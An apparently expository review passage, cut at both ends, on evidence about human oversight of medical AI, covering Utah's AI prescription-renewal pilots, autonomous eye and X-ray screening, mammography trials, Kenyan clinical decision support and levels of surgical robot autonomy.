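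Researchers have since pooled studies of clinicians using language models in particular. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises two such reviews, by Wang and colleagues (2026) and Chen and colleagues (2026). The reviews found that clinicians with a language model did better on average on several measures of diagnosis than clinicians without one, though the benefit varied with the model, the study design and the type of case. They also found a substantial risk of bias, including publication bias, which arises when studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) likewise describes a 2026 meta-analysis as finding possible benefits that depend on the task, with substantial uncertainty.

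These findings give a hospital some reason to let its doctors use a language model. They provide little evidence on whether a law should require a doctor to approve what the model does, because they mainly compare doctors using a model with doctors working unaided. Trials that also tested the AI alone had less favourable results for doctors working with AI. Bokov and colleagues cite another trial from Goh's group, a 2025 study of decisions about treatment and care. Doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it, but they took longer and did not reliably outperform GPT-4 alone.

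### An eye test and an X-ray reader

Some medical AI already works without a clinician checking each result. The best-known example is IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes that can lead to blindness. In 2018 the FDA authorised it to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months. If the images are too poor, it gives no result.

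Michael Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested software that detects diabetic retinopathy on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, above the minimum targets of 85% and 82.5% set in advance. If 100 people in 1,000 had retinopathy, the software would find 87 of them, miss 13 and refer about 84 people without it by mistake. A specialist would examine everyone the software referred and could dismiss the false alarms, but nobody would check the people it cleared until their next test.

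Referral therefore provides a human check on false alarms but none on missed disease. This would work poorly for strokes, but it works fairly well for retinopathy because the disease usually develops slowly, so the next annual test has a good chance of finding a missed case before the patient loses sight.

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report normal chest X-rays by itself. It leaves any image it can't classify as normal with enough confidence to a radiologist. Louis Plesner and colleagues (2023) ran it on old X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images, whereas the radiologists' original reports had mentioned an abnormality in only 72% of the abnormal images they covered. But it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal images.

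In that test, the software would have written 130 reports by itself and been wrong in 10 of them, about one in 13. Only one of the 10 images showed a critical abnormality. This level of safety depends on the software handling only about 8% of all the X-rays. A department could save more time by letting the software clear images when it is less certain, but it would miss more disease.

Neither product replaces a doctor's general judgement. LumineticsCore is for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and it does not look for glaucoma or other eye diseases. Because the task is narrow, researchers can test the product on patients much like those who will use it, and a target for average accuracy can then replace a check on each patient. If the clinic changes its camera or begins testing a different kind of patient, the target is no longer a reliable safeguard, and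 no reviewer is there to notice odd results.

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a July 2026 federal proposal to create a separate Medicare payment category for such software, with 21 billing codes that include AI tests for diabetic retinopathy.

### How Doctronic renews a prescription in Utah

Utah is trying to reach the same goal in a different way, by having doctors check everything at first and then withdraw in stages. A 2024 law allows the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, together with the relevant professional regulator, to suspend certain rules for one company for a limited time. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement under this law with Doctronic, which offers medical advice from an AI chatbot and video visits with doctors.

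To renew a prescription with Doctronic's software, a patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the label or bottle. The software compares the photograph with Surescripts, an electronic record of prescriptions. The patient then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new symptoms and recent tests. If everything fits the guidelines, the software approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and it must pass complicated or contradictory cases to a doctor. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports a price of $4 per renewal and a list of 190 eligible medicines.

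Accounts of the stages differ. Becker's reported in January 2026 that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The signed text, which the state published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets these terms instead:

- For the first 250 patients in total, a doctor reviews every decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
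- For the next 1,000 patients, the prescription goes out at once and a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
- From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The state later changed the first stage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now moves to the second stage separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and only with the office's approval. Under the original terms, prior review for blood thinners could have ended after 250 patients who mostly took blood pressure tablets and antidepressants, even if the doctors had seen only a handful of requests for blood thinners.

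A patient whose prescription is renewed in the second stage may have taken the medicine for days before a doctor reads the file. The doctor can still stop the treatment and report a fault in the software, but can no longer prevent the first dose.

### The first five months

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results the state published in May 2026, when doctors were still reviewing every request in advance. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations and asked for more information about the rest, which went to a second doctor. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate.

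The second figure could not have been lower than the first, because a second doctor looked only at the renewals the first had questioned. If second doctors had also read the other 91%, they might have objected to some. Doctronic's own doctors did all the reviewing, though the state has begun an independent review. The company's doctors also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the file might look complete, as a drafted message does when it lacks a warning.

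The percentages also give a rough estimate of the first review's effect. Of 1,000 requests, the software would recommend 720 for renewal, and the first doctor would question about 65 of those. The second doctor would side with the software on about 43 of the 65, and neither doctor would approve the other 22 or so. If the second doctor was always right, the first review held up about twice as many sound renewals as doubtful ones. The review could still be worthwhile, since an extra question does the patient little harm and a wrong renewal can cause a bleed or a fall.

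When the software referred a case to a doctor for clinical reasons instead of recommending renewal, the doctors agreed 69% of the time and called the other 31% of referrals overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more requests. That would help patients who now wait unnecessarily. But the 91% and 97% figures were measured on the cautious version, so a less cautious one would need new measurements.

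According to an update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident in about the first three months of the pilot. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its software and doctors as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to trick the software found weaknesses, which the office considered unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. The lack of reported serious incidents is encouraging, but a doctor had approved every prescription, so it reflects how the system performed under supervision.

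### The licensing board's call to suspend

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They objected that the AI would authorise refills without adequate clinical oversight, and that they had learned of the pilot only after it was live. Hooper Lundy reports that the board considers itself best placed to judge whether a refill decision meets the standard of care.

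The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) states that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that the board's role was advisory, and that a licensed doctor was still reviewing every refill. Officials invited the board to look at the data with them.

The officials' reply was a fair answer to the demand for an immediate halt, since the board's members had no reason to think that unreviewed prescriptions were already going out. But it did not address their main worry, about the later stages, because the pilot is meant to phase out the safeguard the officials cited.

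In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) acknowledged that Surescripts shows which medicines a patient has received but not blood tests, blood pressure readings or a diagnosis the patient fails to mention. It also conceded that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which Doctronic treats. The office nevertheless advised against requiring access to a patient's full record. It recommended that Doctronic ask for the record or offer a free video visit, and note the reason if the patient declined both.

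One argument in the memo was that the list of medicines already left out those for which a full record would matter most. But the memo also proposed that patients on the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel should have current blood test results on file, answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor after about 90 days. It proposed a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, too. These precautions are sensible, but they suggest that the list still included medicines for which a full record matters.

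The state has since taken two medicines off the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills. It has also set up a working group with the board.

### Legion, Nolla and the newer pilots

Doctronic's agreement lists how often doctors agree with the AI as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Later agreements set clearer conditions. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants, must reach more than 98% agreement in its first stage and more than 99% in its second, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's early results would have missed both thresholds, even on the more generous count of 97%.

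On 5 October 2026 the state announced three more pilots. August AI's software will renew existing prescriptions for stable adults and screen these patients for suicidal thoughts. Expect Fitness will draw up exercise plans for women with pelvic floor disorders, which physical therapists will review at first. Nolla Health goes further than any of the refill companies because its AI chooses a treatment for a new patient. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Intermountain and University of Utah Health have also signed on to the state's programme.

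Nolla treats mild to moderate acne. The patient photographs their face from five angles and answers health questions. The software then scores the acne and picks one of eight creams or gels. Certain facts, including pregnancy, severe acne and an age under 18, trigger a "hard stop", which blocks the prescription or sends the case to a doctor.

HealthDay (2026) reports that a physician will review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. Holland & Knight's summary of the agreement and the state's guidance both specify two physicians, which is probably right. To advance, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops.

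| Company | Review before issue | Review of every case afterwards | Later sample | Agreement needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, as signed | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5% to 10% a month | No figure |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

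Nolla's lower figure is defensible, because two doctors may reasonably choose different acne creams and the usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The rule on hard stops covers the mistakes that could do lasting harm. Unlike a single agreement rate, it also separates serious errors from differences in preference. The section on external audits discusses how much confidence 100 or 250 reviewed cases can give.

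In the newer treatment pilots, the state also requires a company that has a critical system failure or a severe adverse event to report it within 24 hours and return to having doctors review every case. The licensing board had a larger role this time. HealthDay reports that Nolla met with board members before approval and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

### The case against requiring a reviewer

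The first argument for letting AI act alone is accuracy. In Everett's trial, the doctors did not improve on the AI's score, and in Vaccaro's pooled results, when the AI was more accurate than people, adding people tended to make the results worse. If an AI becomes clearly better than its reviewers at a well-defined task, a law that gives the reviewers the final decision will cause some of the errors it was supposed to prevent.

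They can also argue that refusing to let the AI act causes harm. Utah's memo cites an estimate that 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, and new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. It links missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Refill delays explain only part of that figure. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions, including their cost. Still, a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets is at risk, and a reviewer who takes three days to approve a refill adds to that risk.

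Human review of refills is often less careful than it sounds. According to the memo, clinicians covering for colleagues ordinarily work through queues of requests with little individual checking. Utah pharmacists may already supply an emergency refill of a non-controlled medicine without the prescriber's approval. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) presents the pilot as affordable care that doctors are resisting. It cites a comparison where Doctronic's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. However, the comparison used 500 urgent-care consultations, and Doctronic's founders were among the researchers.

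### The case for keeping one

Defenders of requiring a clinician can reply that accuracy on tested cases is weak evidence of how an AI will handle a kind of patient nobody thought to test. For example, a woman might ask for another 90 days of metformin, a diabetes medicine that can become dangerous when the kidneys fail. A hospital may have found last month that her kidneys are failing, but if she did not understand what it told her, she might not mention it. Surescripts would show only that she had collected her tablets on time. A doctor who knew her, or who opened her hospital record, could stop the renewal.

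A fault in software can also harm many patients before anyone notices. Suppose Doctronic renewed 10,000 prescriptions a month and a fault made 10 of them dangerous. Doctors reviewing a random 5% sample would miss all 10 about 60% of the time, even if they recognised every dangerous renewal they saw. If they reviewed every renewal, they would have a chance to catch the first dangerous one.

Reason quotes John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, asking whether diagnostic tests will come next after prescriptions. Within months, Utah had approved software that assesses acne and chooses the treatment, so his concern had some basis. But acne cream is a cautious next step, and expansion is objectionable only if it goes further than the evidence supports.

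In the metformin example, a doctor who reads only the AI's summary would also approve the refill, because the summary would not mention the patient's kidneys. Protecting her requires information that the software lacks. A rule could secure this by requiring the medical record or a recent blood test, whether or not a doctor approves each renewal. For apixaban, where a mistake can cause a fatal bleed, it would be reasonable to require both the record and a doctor's approval. For an acne cream, a doctor's approval of every prescription probably adds little once the software has proved reliable at applying its hard stops.

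Utah's staged design cannot settle the dispute by itself, because it measures how often doctors agree with the AI, and when they disagree, either could be wrong. A stronger test would randomly assign renewals to the AI alone or to the AI with a reviewing doctor. Outside doctors with the full medical record would then judge both sets without knowing which was which. The test would also have to count the patients who went without their medicine while waiting for a renewal.

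## Trials and records from everyday care

Researchers have to follow people through ordinary care to learn what happens to patients, because planted errors and written cases cannot show it. The largest studies to do this come from breast screening, and they are also the strongest evidence that AI can be safe under a clinician's supervision. By contrast, according to *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, older computer-aided detection software did well in experiments but led to more recalls and biopsies in real screening without improving cancer detection.

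### Sweden's MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) enrolled 105,934 women in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Once staff had taken a woman's mammogram, a computer randomly assigned it to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, which is standard in Europe. In the other group, a commercial system called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7% that scored 10.

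Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were told to read the images first and turn on the marks at the end. They were also told to recall any woman in the highest-risk 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

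| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screens, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The additional cancers were mainly small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. However, 23 of the 76 additional cancers were in situ, which means they had not invaded the surrounding tissue and may never do so. Finding a cancer that would never have caused harm is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to needless treatment. None of the additional ductal in situ cancers were of the lowest grade, which is the most likely to be harmless.

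The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. If a single reader with AI missed more cancers than two readers without it, some of the missed cancers would later be diagnosed as interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report the rates in the table, equivalent to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the control group. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as the trial was designed to do, but did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless announced the result as fewer missed cancers. The rise in sensitivity was statistically clear.

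This is good evidence that the procedure was at least as safe as standard reading over two years. It comes from one group of 16 mostly experienced radiologists, who used one make of X-ray machine and one AI product. Sánchez adds that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

### Germany's safety net

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the PRAIM study, which followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each radiologist could choose, case by case, whether to use viewing software with AI from the company Vara. The AI group was the 260,739 women whose mammograms were read with this software by at least one radiologist.

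The software tagged the least suspicious mammograms, more than half of the total, as "normal". It also had what the researchers call a safety net. If a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the software had rated highly suspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could change the decision or reject the suggestion.

| In the AI group | Women |
|---|---|
| AI considered the mammogram highly suspicious | 3,959 |
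| Radiologist had cleared it, so an alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the suggestion | 1,077 |
| Recalled for more tests as a result | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

The alert appeared for fewer than one woman in 100, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. These 204 cancers were 12% of all those found in the AI group. Eisemann's team writes that they would otherwise have been missed. That is probably true of most, but a second radiologist also read each mammogram and might have found some of them. Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and only follow-up over two to three years can show how many of those women had cancer.

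After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women. The adjustment matters a great deal because some radiologists read the "normal" cases with the AI software and then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the control group. The researchers, who included Vara staff, ran several checks that supported their correction, but a randomised trial like MASAI would not have needed it.

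### What the radiologists added

Both studies tested the combined effect of the software, its thresholds, the number of readers and the radiologists' skill. Neither had a group in which the AI decided alone, so they cannot show how much of the safety was due to the radiologists. In PRAIM's safety net, the software checked the radiologist, so the 204 cancers are strong evidence for letting AI review human decisions but do not show that humans review AI well.

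The published counts still give a rough idea of what the radiologists did. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the first 80,000 women in MASAI. The software placed 490 women in the AI group in its highest risk category. Radiologists recalled 189 of them, and 136 of those had cancer. Automatically recalling all 490 would have added 301 women to the group's 861 recalls, an increase of about a third. A few of the 301 may have had a cancer that the radiologist wrongly dismissed, but most of the decisions not to recall probably spared a healthy woman more tests.

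Radiologists seldom found cancer when the software had rated it unlikely. Among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, they found six cancers, or about one for every 5,000 mammograms.

The German figures are similar. The AI tagged 154,891 mammograms in its group as normal. Radiologists nevertheless recalled 1,905 of these women and found cancer in 20, or about 94 healthy women recalled for each cancer. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each mammogram tagged normal. At that speed, reading them all once would take almost 1,700 hours, or 84 hours per cancer found. Eisemann's team calculated that if nobody had read these mammograms, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower.

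By the break-even condition, the reviewers of the "normal" mammograms added far more errors than they removed. People can reasonably disagree about whether finding a cancer early justifies 94 needless recalls and two weeks of a radiologist's time. A screening programme with too few radiologists might find more cancers by using those two weeks to read other images.

However, the radiologists might have found more than 20 cancers if the tag had not reassured them. The AI also assessed the control group's mammograms and classed 107,164 as normal. Radiologists who read these without the AI viewer found 25 cancers, or 0.23 per 1,000, compared with 0.13 per 1,000 in the AI group. At the control group's rate, the AI group's radiologists would have found about 36. The shortfall of 16 is consistent with the Nottingham experiment, which suggests that readers search less carefully after an all-clear.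 But the numbers are small, and the shortfall has another possible explanation. The tag was already visible in the list of cases, so a radiologist who doubted it may have opened the mammogram in the usual viewer, which had better tools for a close look.

Lång's team designed MASAI so that the software would influence radiologists, hoping that seeing its scores would help them recall fewer healthy women when the score was low and miss fewer cancers when it was high. The team concluded that harmful automation bias had not appeared, because the rate of false alarms was unchanged, but that rate does not measure missed cancers. The later figures on interval cancers are a better test of those, and they show no increase, though they cannot exclude a small one. Lång's team also warned that good results could lead radiologists to rely too heavily on AI over time.

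### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

General practice is a harder test, because patients can arrive with any complaint and most diagnoses can't be confirmed by a scan or biopsy. Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed largely by clinical officers, who are practitioners with a three-year diploma. Its tool, AI Consult, uses a large language model to check what the clinician enters in the patient's record and warns of possible mistakes unprompted. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that an older system of fixed rules had struggled with the variety of cases, and that the challenge with an early AI version was to give warnings at the right moments without tiring clinicians with alerts.

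The 2025 study covered about 40,000 visits. Clinicians were randomly assigned either to have AI Consult or to work as usual, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2026), a conference summary by staff of Penda, OpenAI and Kenya's health ministry. Muriuki (2025) reports in *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds* that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

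Fewer errors should mean healthier patients, but the effect may be too small to measure. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues looked for it in a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which by then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Randomising clinicians instead of patients made sense because a clinician who reads the AI's advice about one patient may remember it when treating the next. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, this was one of the first randomised trials to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes.

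Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 (2.0%) in the control group. But the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, one of which supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The tool might prevent up to 13 failures in 1,000 patients or cause one.

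The AI group had 14 deaths or hospital admissions and the control group had 17, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the AI. With so few events, the trial could not have detected a rare harm. The researchers estimated that they would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in outcomes this severe.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the records were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in those from the AI group. This fits the earlier finding of fewer errors, but it calls for caution because a clinician who writes fuller notes can look more accurate to someone who judges only the notes.

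### How the Kenyan clinicians handled the advice

The trial also provides rare data on how clinicians respond to AI advice in real care. A panel examined 1,000 cases in which the software had raised its most serious alert, which flags something in the record as wrong or harmful. The panel considered the AI's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 284 cases.

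The advice was sound in all but 82 cases, so at least 634 of the 716 unjustified responses were to sound advice. These clinicians apparently erred mainly by underusing good advice, so the trial may have understated what the software could do if clinicians used it better.

The opposite fault appeared in records from July to September 2024, before the trial. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), much the same research team had physicians review 1,469 real patient visits at Penda's clinics. The physicians found actively harmful AI recommendations, none of them planted, in 115 visits, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final record. The clinicians therefore caught about 42%, close to the 39% in the Nottingham experiment and the one-third in Biro's test of drafted messages.

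The tool may still have done more good than harm in 2024. It led clinicians to remove a risk from their own notes in 118 visits, and they adopted a harmful recommendation in 67. This comparison assumes that the harms were similarly severe, and a recommendation in the record does not prove that the patient received the treatment.

These clinicians accepted more than half of the harmful advice in one period and did not fully use most of the sound advice in another. The comparison is loose because the software versions differed, as did the kinds of advice that the reviewers examined. But it suggests that the problem was telling good advice from bad, and that trusting the software more or less overall would not solve it.

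### Colonoscopy after the arrival of AI

Clinicians may become less able to overrule AI after months of working with it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight possible growths on the screen, and it works well while it is on. In one randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, doctors using AI found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% for doctors working without it.

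In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres had performed without AI, in either the three months before the centres introduced it or the three months after. Sánchez reports that the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for other factors.

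The result is worrying, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the season, the mix of patients or a trend that had already begun. Doctors may also have kept their skill but paid less attention in examinations without AI because they expected help that was not there. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over years, so a change in attention seems at least as likely. The cause makes little difference to a patient whose adenoma is missed, but it determines how the hospital should respond, since practice restores a lost skill but may not restore attention.

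Later research has not settled the question. Sánchez searched four databases up to August 2026 and found no other study that directly measured clinicians' unaided performance after they had used AI. Sánchez searched alone and excluded papers that had not been peer reviewed, so the search may have missed some studies. In the closest laboratory evidence, Vicente and Matute found that volunteers kept making an AI's characteristic mistake after the researchers switched the AI off.

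MASAI offers a little indirect evidence on the other side. Its radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read with or without AI, so the same people read both groups' mammograms for 20 months. Their detection rate without AI was 5.1 per 1,000 among the first 80,000 women and 5.0 in the whole trial, which shows no sign of a steep decline. But because of the die rolls, they did about half of their sessions unaided, which is close to the regular hands-on practice that Bainbridge recommended. A hospital that uses AI for every image would not provide that practice.

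### Why a single session is too short

Participants in an experiment that lasts an afternoon have no time to learn when the software is reliable, grow tired of its alerts or lose practice, so the experiment cannot measure these effects. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with use.

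Comparing the results of people with different histories of using the software separates four effects. Suppose, with invented figures, that doctors who have never used AI find adenomas in 28% of patients. The rate is 38% on their first day with AI, 35% after a year of constant use, and 22% if the hospital then switches the AI off.

| Effect | Comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use of AI, against never having had it | 38 − 28 = +10 points |
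| Habituation | AI all along, against first use today | 35 − 38 = −3 points |
| Global | AI all along, against never having had it | 35 − 28 = +7 points |
| Skilling | AI until now but not today, against never having had it | 22 − 28 = −6 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and habituation. A one-day experiment would show a gain of 10 points, but the hospital would gain only 7 in the long run and be worse off than before whenever the software was down. Habituation can also be positive. MASAI's gain in cancers found grew from 20% among the first 80,000 women to 29% in the whole trial, and Hernström's team suggests that radiologists may have got used to the AI and learned to trust it. Growing trust would help with the many correct scores, but it could make the rare wrong score harder to catch.

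Budzyń's team tried to measure a skilling effect, but compared doctors' performance with their own earlier performance instead of with that of colleagues who had never used AI. The Kenyan trial came close to measuring a global effect, because each clinician either had the software throughout or never had it, but the trial lasted only 12 weeks. MASAI is harder to classify because its radiologists alternated between reading with and without AI. If using AI had weakened their unaided reading, the control group would have done worse than true AI-free screening, and the AI would have looked better than it was. If they had learned from the AI, it would have looked worse than it was. Wang and Baiocchi show that trials can mislead in this way when they randomise individual decisions made by the same person.

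Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design. In a group of hospitals, some endoscopists would have AI throughout the study and some would never have it. Others would start without it and get it at different times, and the rest would start with it and lose it at different times. Comparing those who have just lost it with those who never had it would give the skilling effect without a before-and-after comparison. The design needs many doctors and a long study. Some of the doctors would also have to give up software that probably helps their patients, which an ethics committee might accept for a few weeks but not for a year. Wang and Baiocchi also assume that the software stays the same throughout, but Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM.

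### Better averages and uncaught errors

As the earlier example of 10,000 women showed, readers can find more cancers overall with AI even if they do worse on the few it misses. The planted-error experiments are therefore compatible with MASAI, in which AI raised sensitivity by almost 7 points.

Among real patients in Germany, the safety net led to the diagnosis of 204 cancers. If the "normal" tag caused the whole shortfall described above, it led to about 16 being missed. On those figures, AI support was clearly worth having, even though it left about 16 women worse off.

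A trial of the whole workflow would be unlikely to detect an effect as small as 16 missed cancers among 154,891 mammograms, or about 0.1 per 1,000. MASAI's result, for example, is compatible with a range from 0.6 fewer to 0.3 more interval cancers per 1,000. Radiologists may therefore fail to catch the AI's mistakes even when average results improve, so a poor catch rate in an experiment doesn't prove that AI makes screening worse.

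Showing the software's findings late may also have helped. PRAIM's alert appeared only after the radiologist had made a decision, and MASAI's marks stayed hidden until the end of the reading. In Nottingham, the marks were part of the reading. But in Pesapane's study, recording their own impression first barely protected radiologists from wrong advice, so timing is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

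If the good results are mostly due to the AI making few errors, they will last only as long as the software stays accurate. If clinicians kept catching about 40% of its errors, an update or a new scanner that doubled the errors would also roughly double the number reaching patients, and each radiologist would see too few to notice the increase. Hospitals have already used inaccurate software for long periods without realising it, as with the Epic sepsis model, discussed in the section on external audits.

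## Surgical robots and navigation: incident reports and laboratory tests

A surgeon may have only a second or two to notice that software is wrong and cannot undo a cut, whereas a radiologist can look at a mammogram again and a doctor can cancel a prescription before the patient collects it. The evidence on surgery is also much more limited than the evidence on screening, and consists mainly of incident reports and of laboratory tests on a few animals or organs.

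### Why an operation is hard to oversee

Agler (2026), an official in the FDA's office for surgical devices, describes the risks and benefits of autonomy in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*. A machine's error may take effect before the user can interrupt it. Users who have less to do may lose track of the state of the patient or the device, which makes them less able to intervene. The system may also fail to adapt to unusual anatomy. The benefits Agler lists are more consistent work, less fatigue for the surgeon and access to procedures in places without specialists.

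It is easy to underestimate how far a surgical robot can move an instrument before the surgeon stops it. A Korean team limited its experimental robot to 5 centimetres a second. At that speed, an instrument heading for an artery would travel 5 centimetres if the surgeon needed one second to notice the danger and press stop.

Stopping a surgical robot can also be dangerous, depending on when it stops. The safe halt that the EU's AI Act calls for is simple for software that reads mammograms, but a robot that halts while cutting a blood vessel leaves the surgeon with a half-cut vessel.

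Surgeons may also be unable to check the software's output by eye. In keyhole surgery they work from a camera image, and tissue or bone can hide the tip of an instrument. Navigation software shows the instrument's position on a scan of the patient, but the surgeon may have no other way to see where the instrument is.

### From copying hands to planning an operation

Researchers usually classify surgical robots on a six-level scale, which *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Gastric Cancer Surgery* compares with the scale for self-driving cars. The version below follows one Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed in 2017. Placing a particular machine on it takes some judgement.

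| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Copies the surgeon's hand movements | Controls every movement | da Vinci |
| 1: assistance | Steadies or restricts a movement | Keeps continuous control | A tool that resists leaving a marked area |
| 2: task autonomy | Performs a set task by itself | Starts the task and watches | Maestro's camera control |
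| 3: conditional autonomy | Proposes a plan and carries it out | Chooses or approves the plan | Research prototypes |
| 4: high autonomy | Makes decisions during the operation | Supervises | None in routine soft-tissue surgery |
| 5: full autonomy | Performs the whole operation | Nothing | None |

Most commercial systems are still at level 0, according to the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*. On the widely used da Vinci robot, the surgeon controls both the camera and the instruments from a console (Nordqvist, 2026, *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*).

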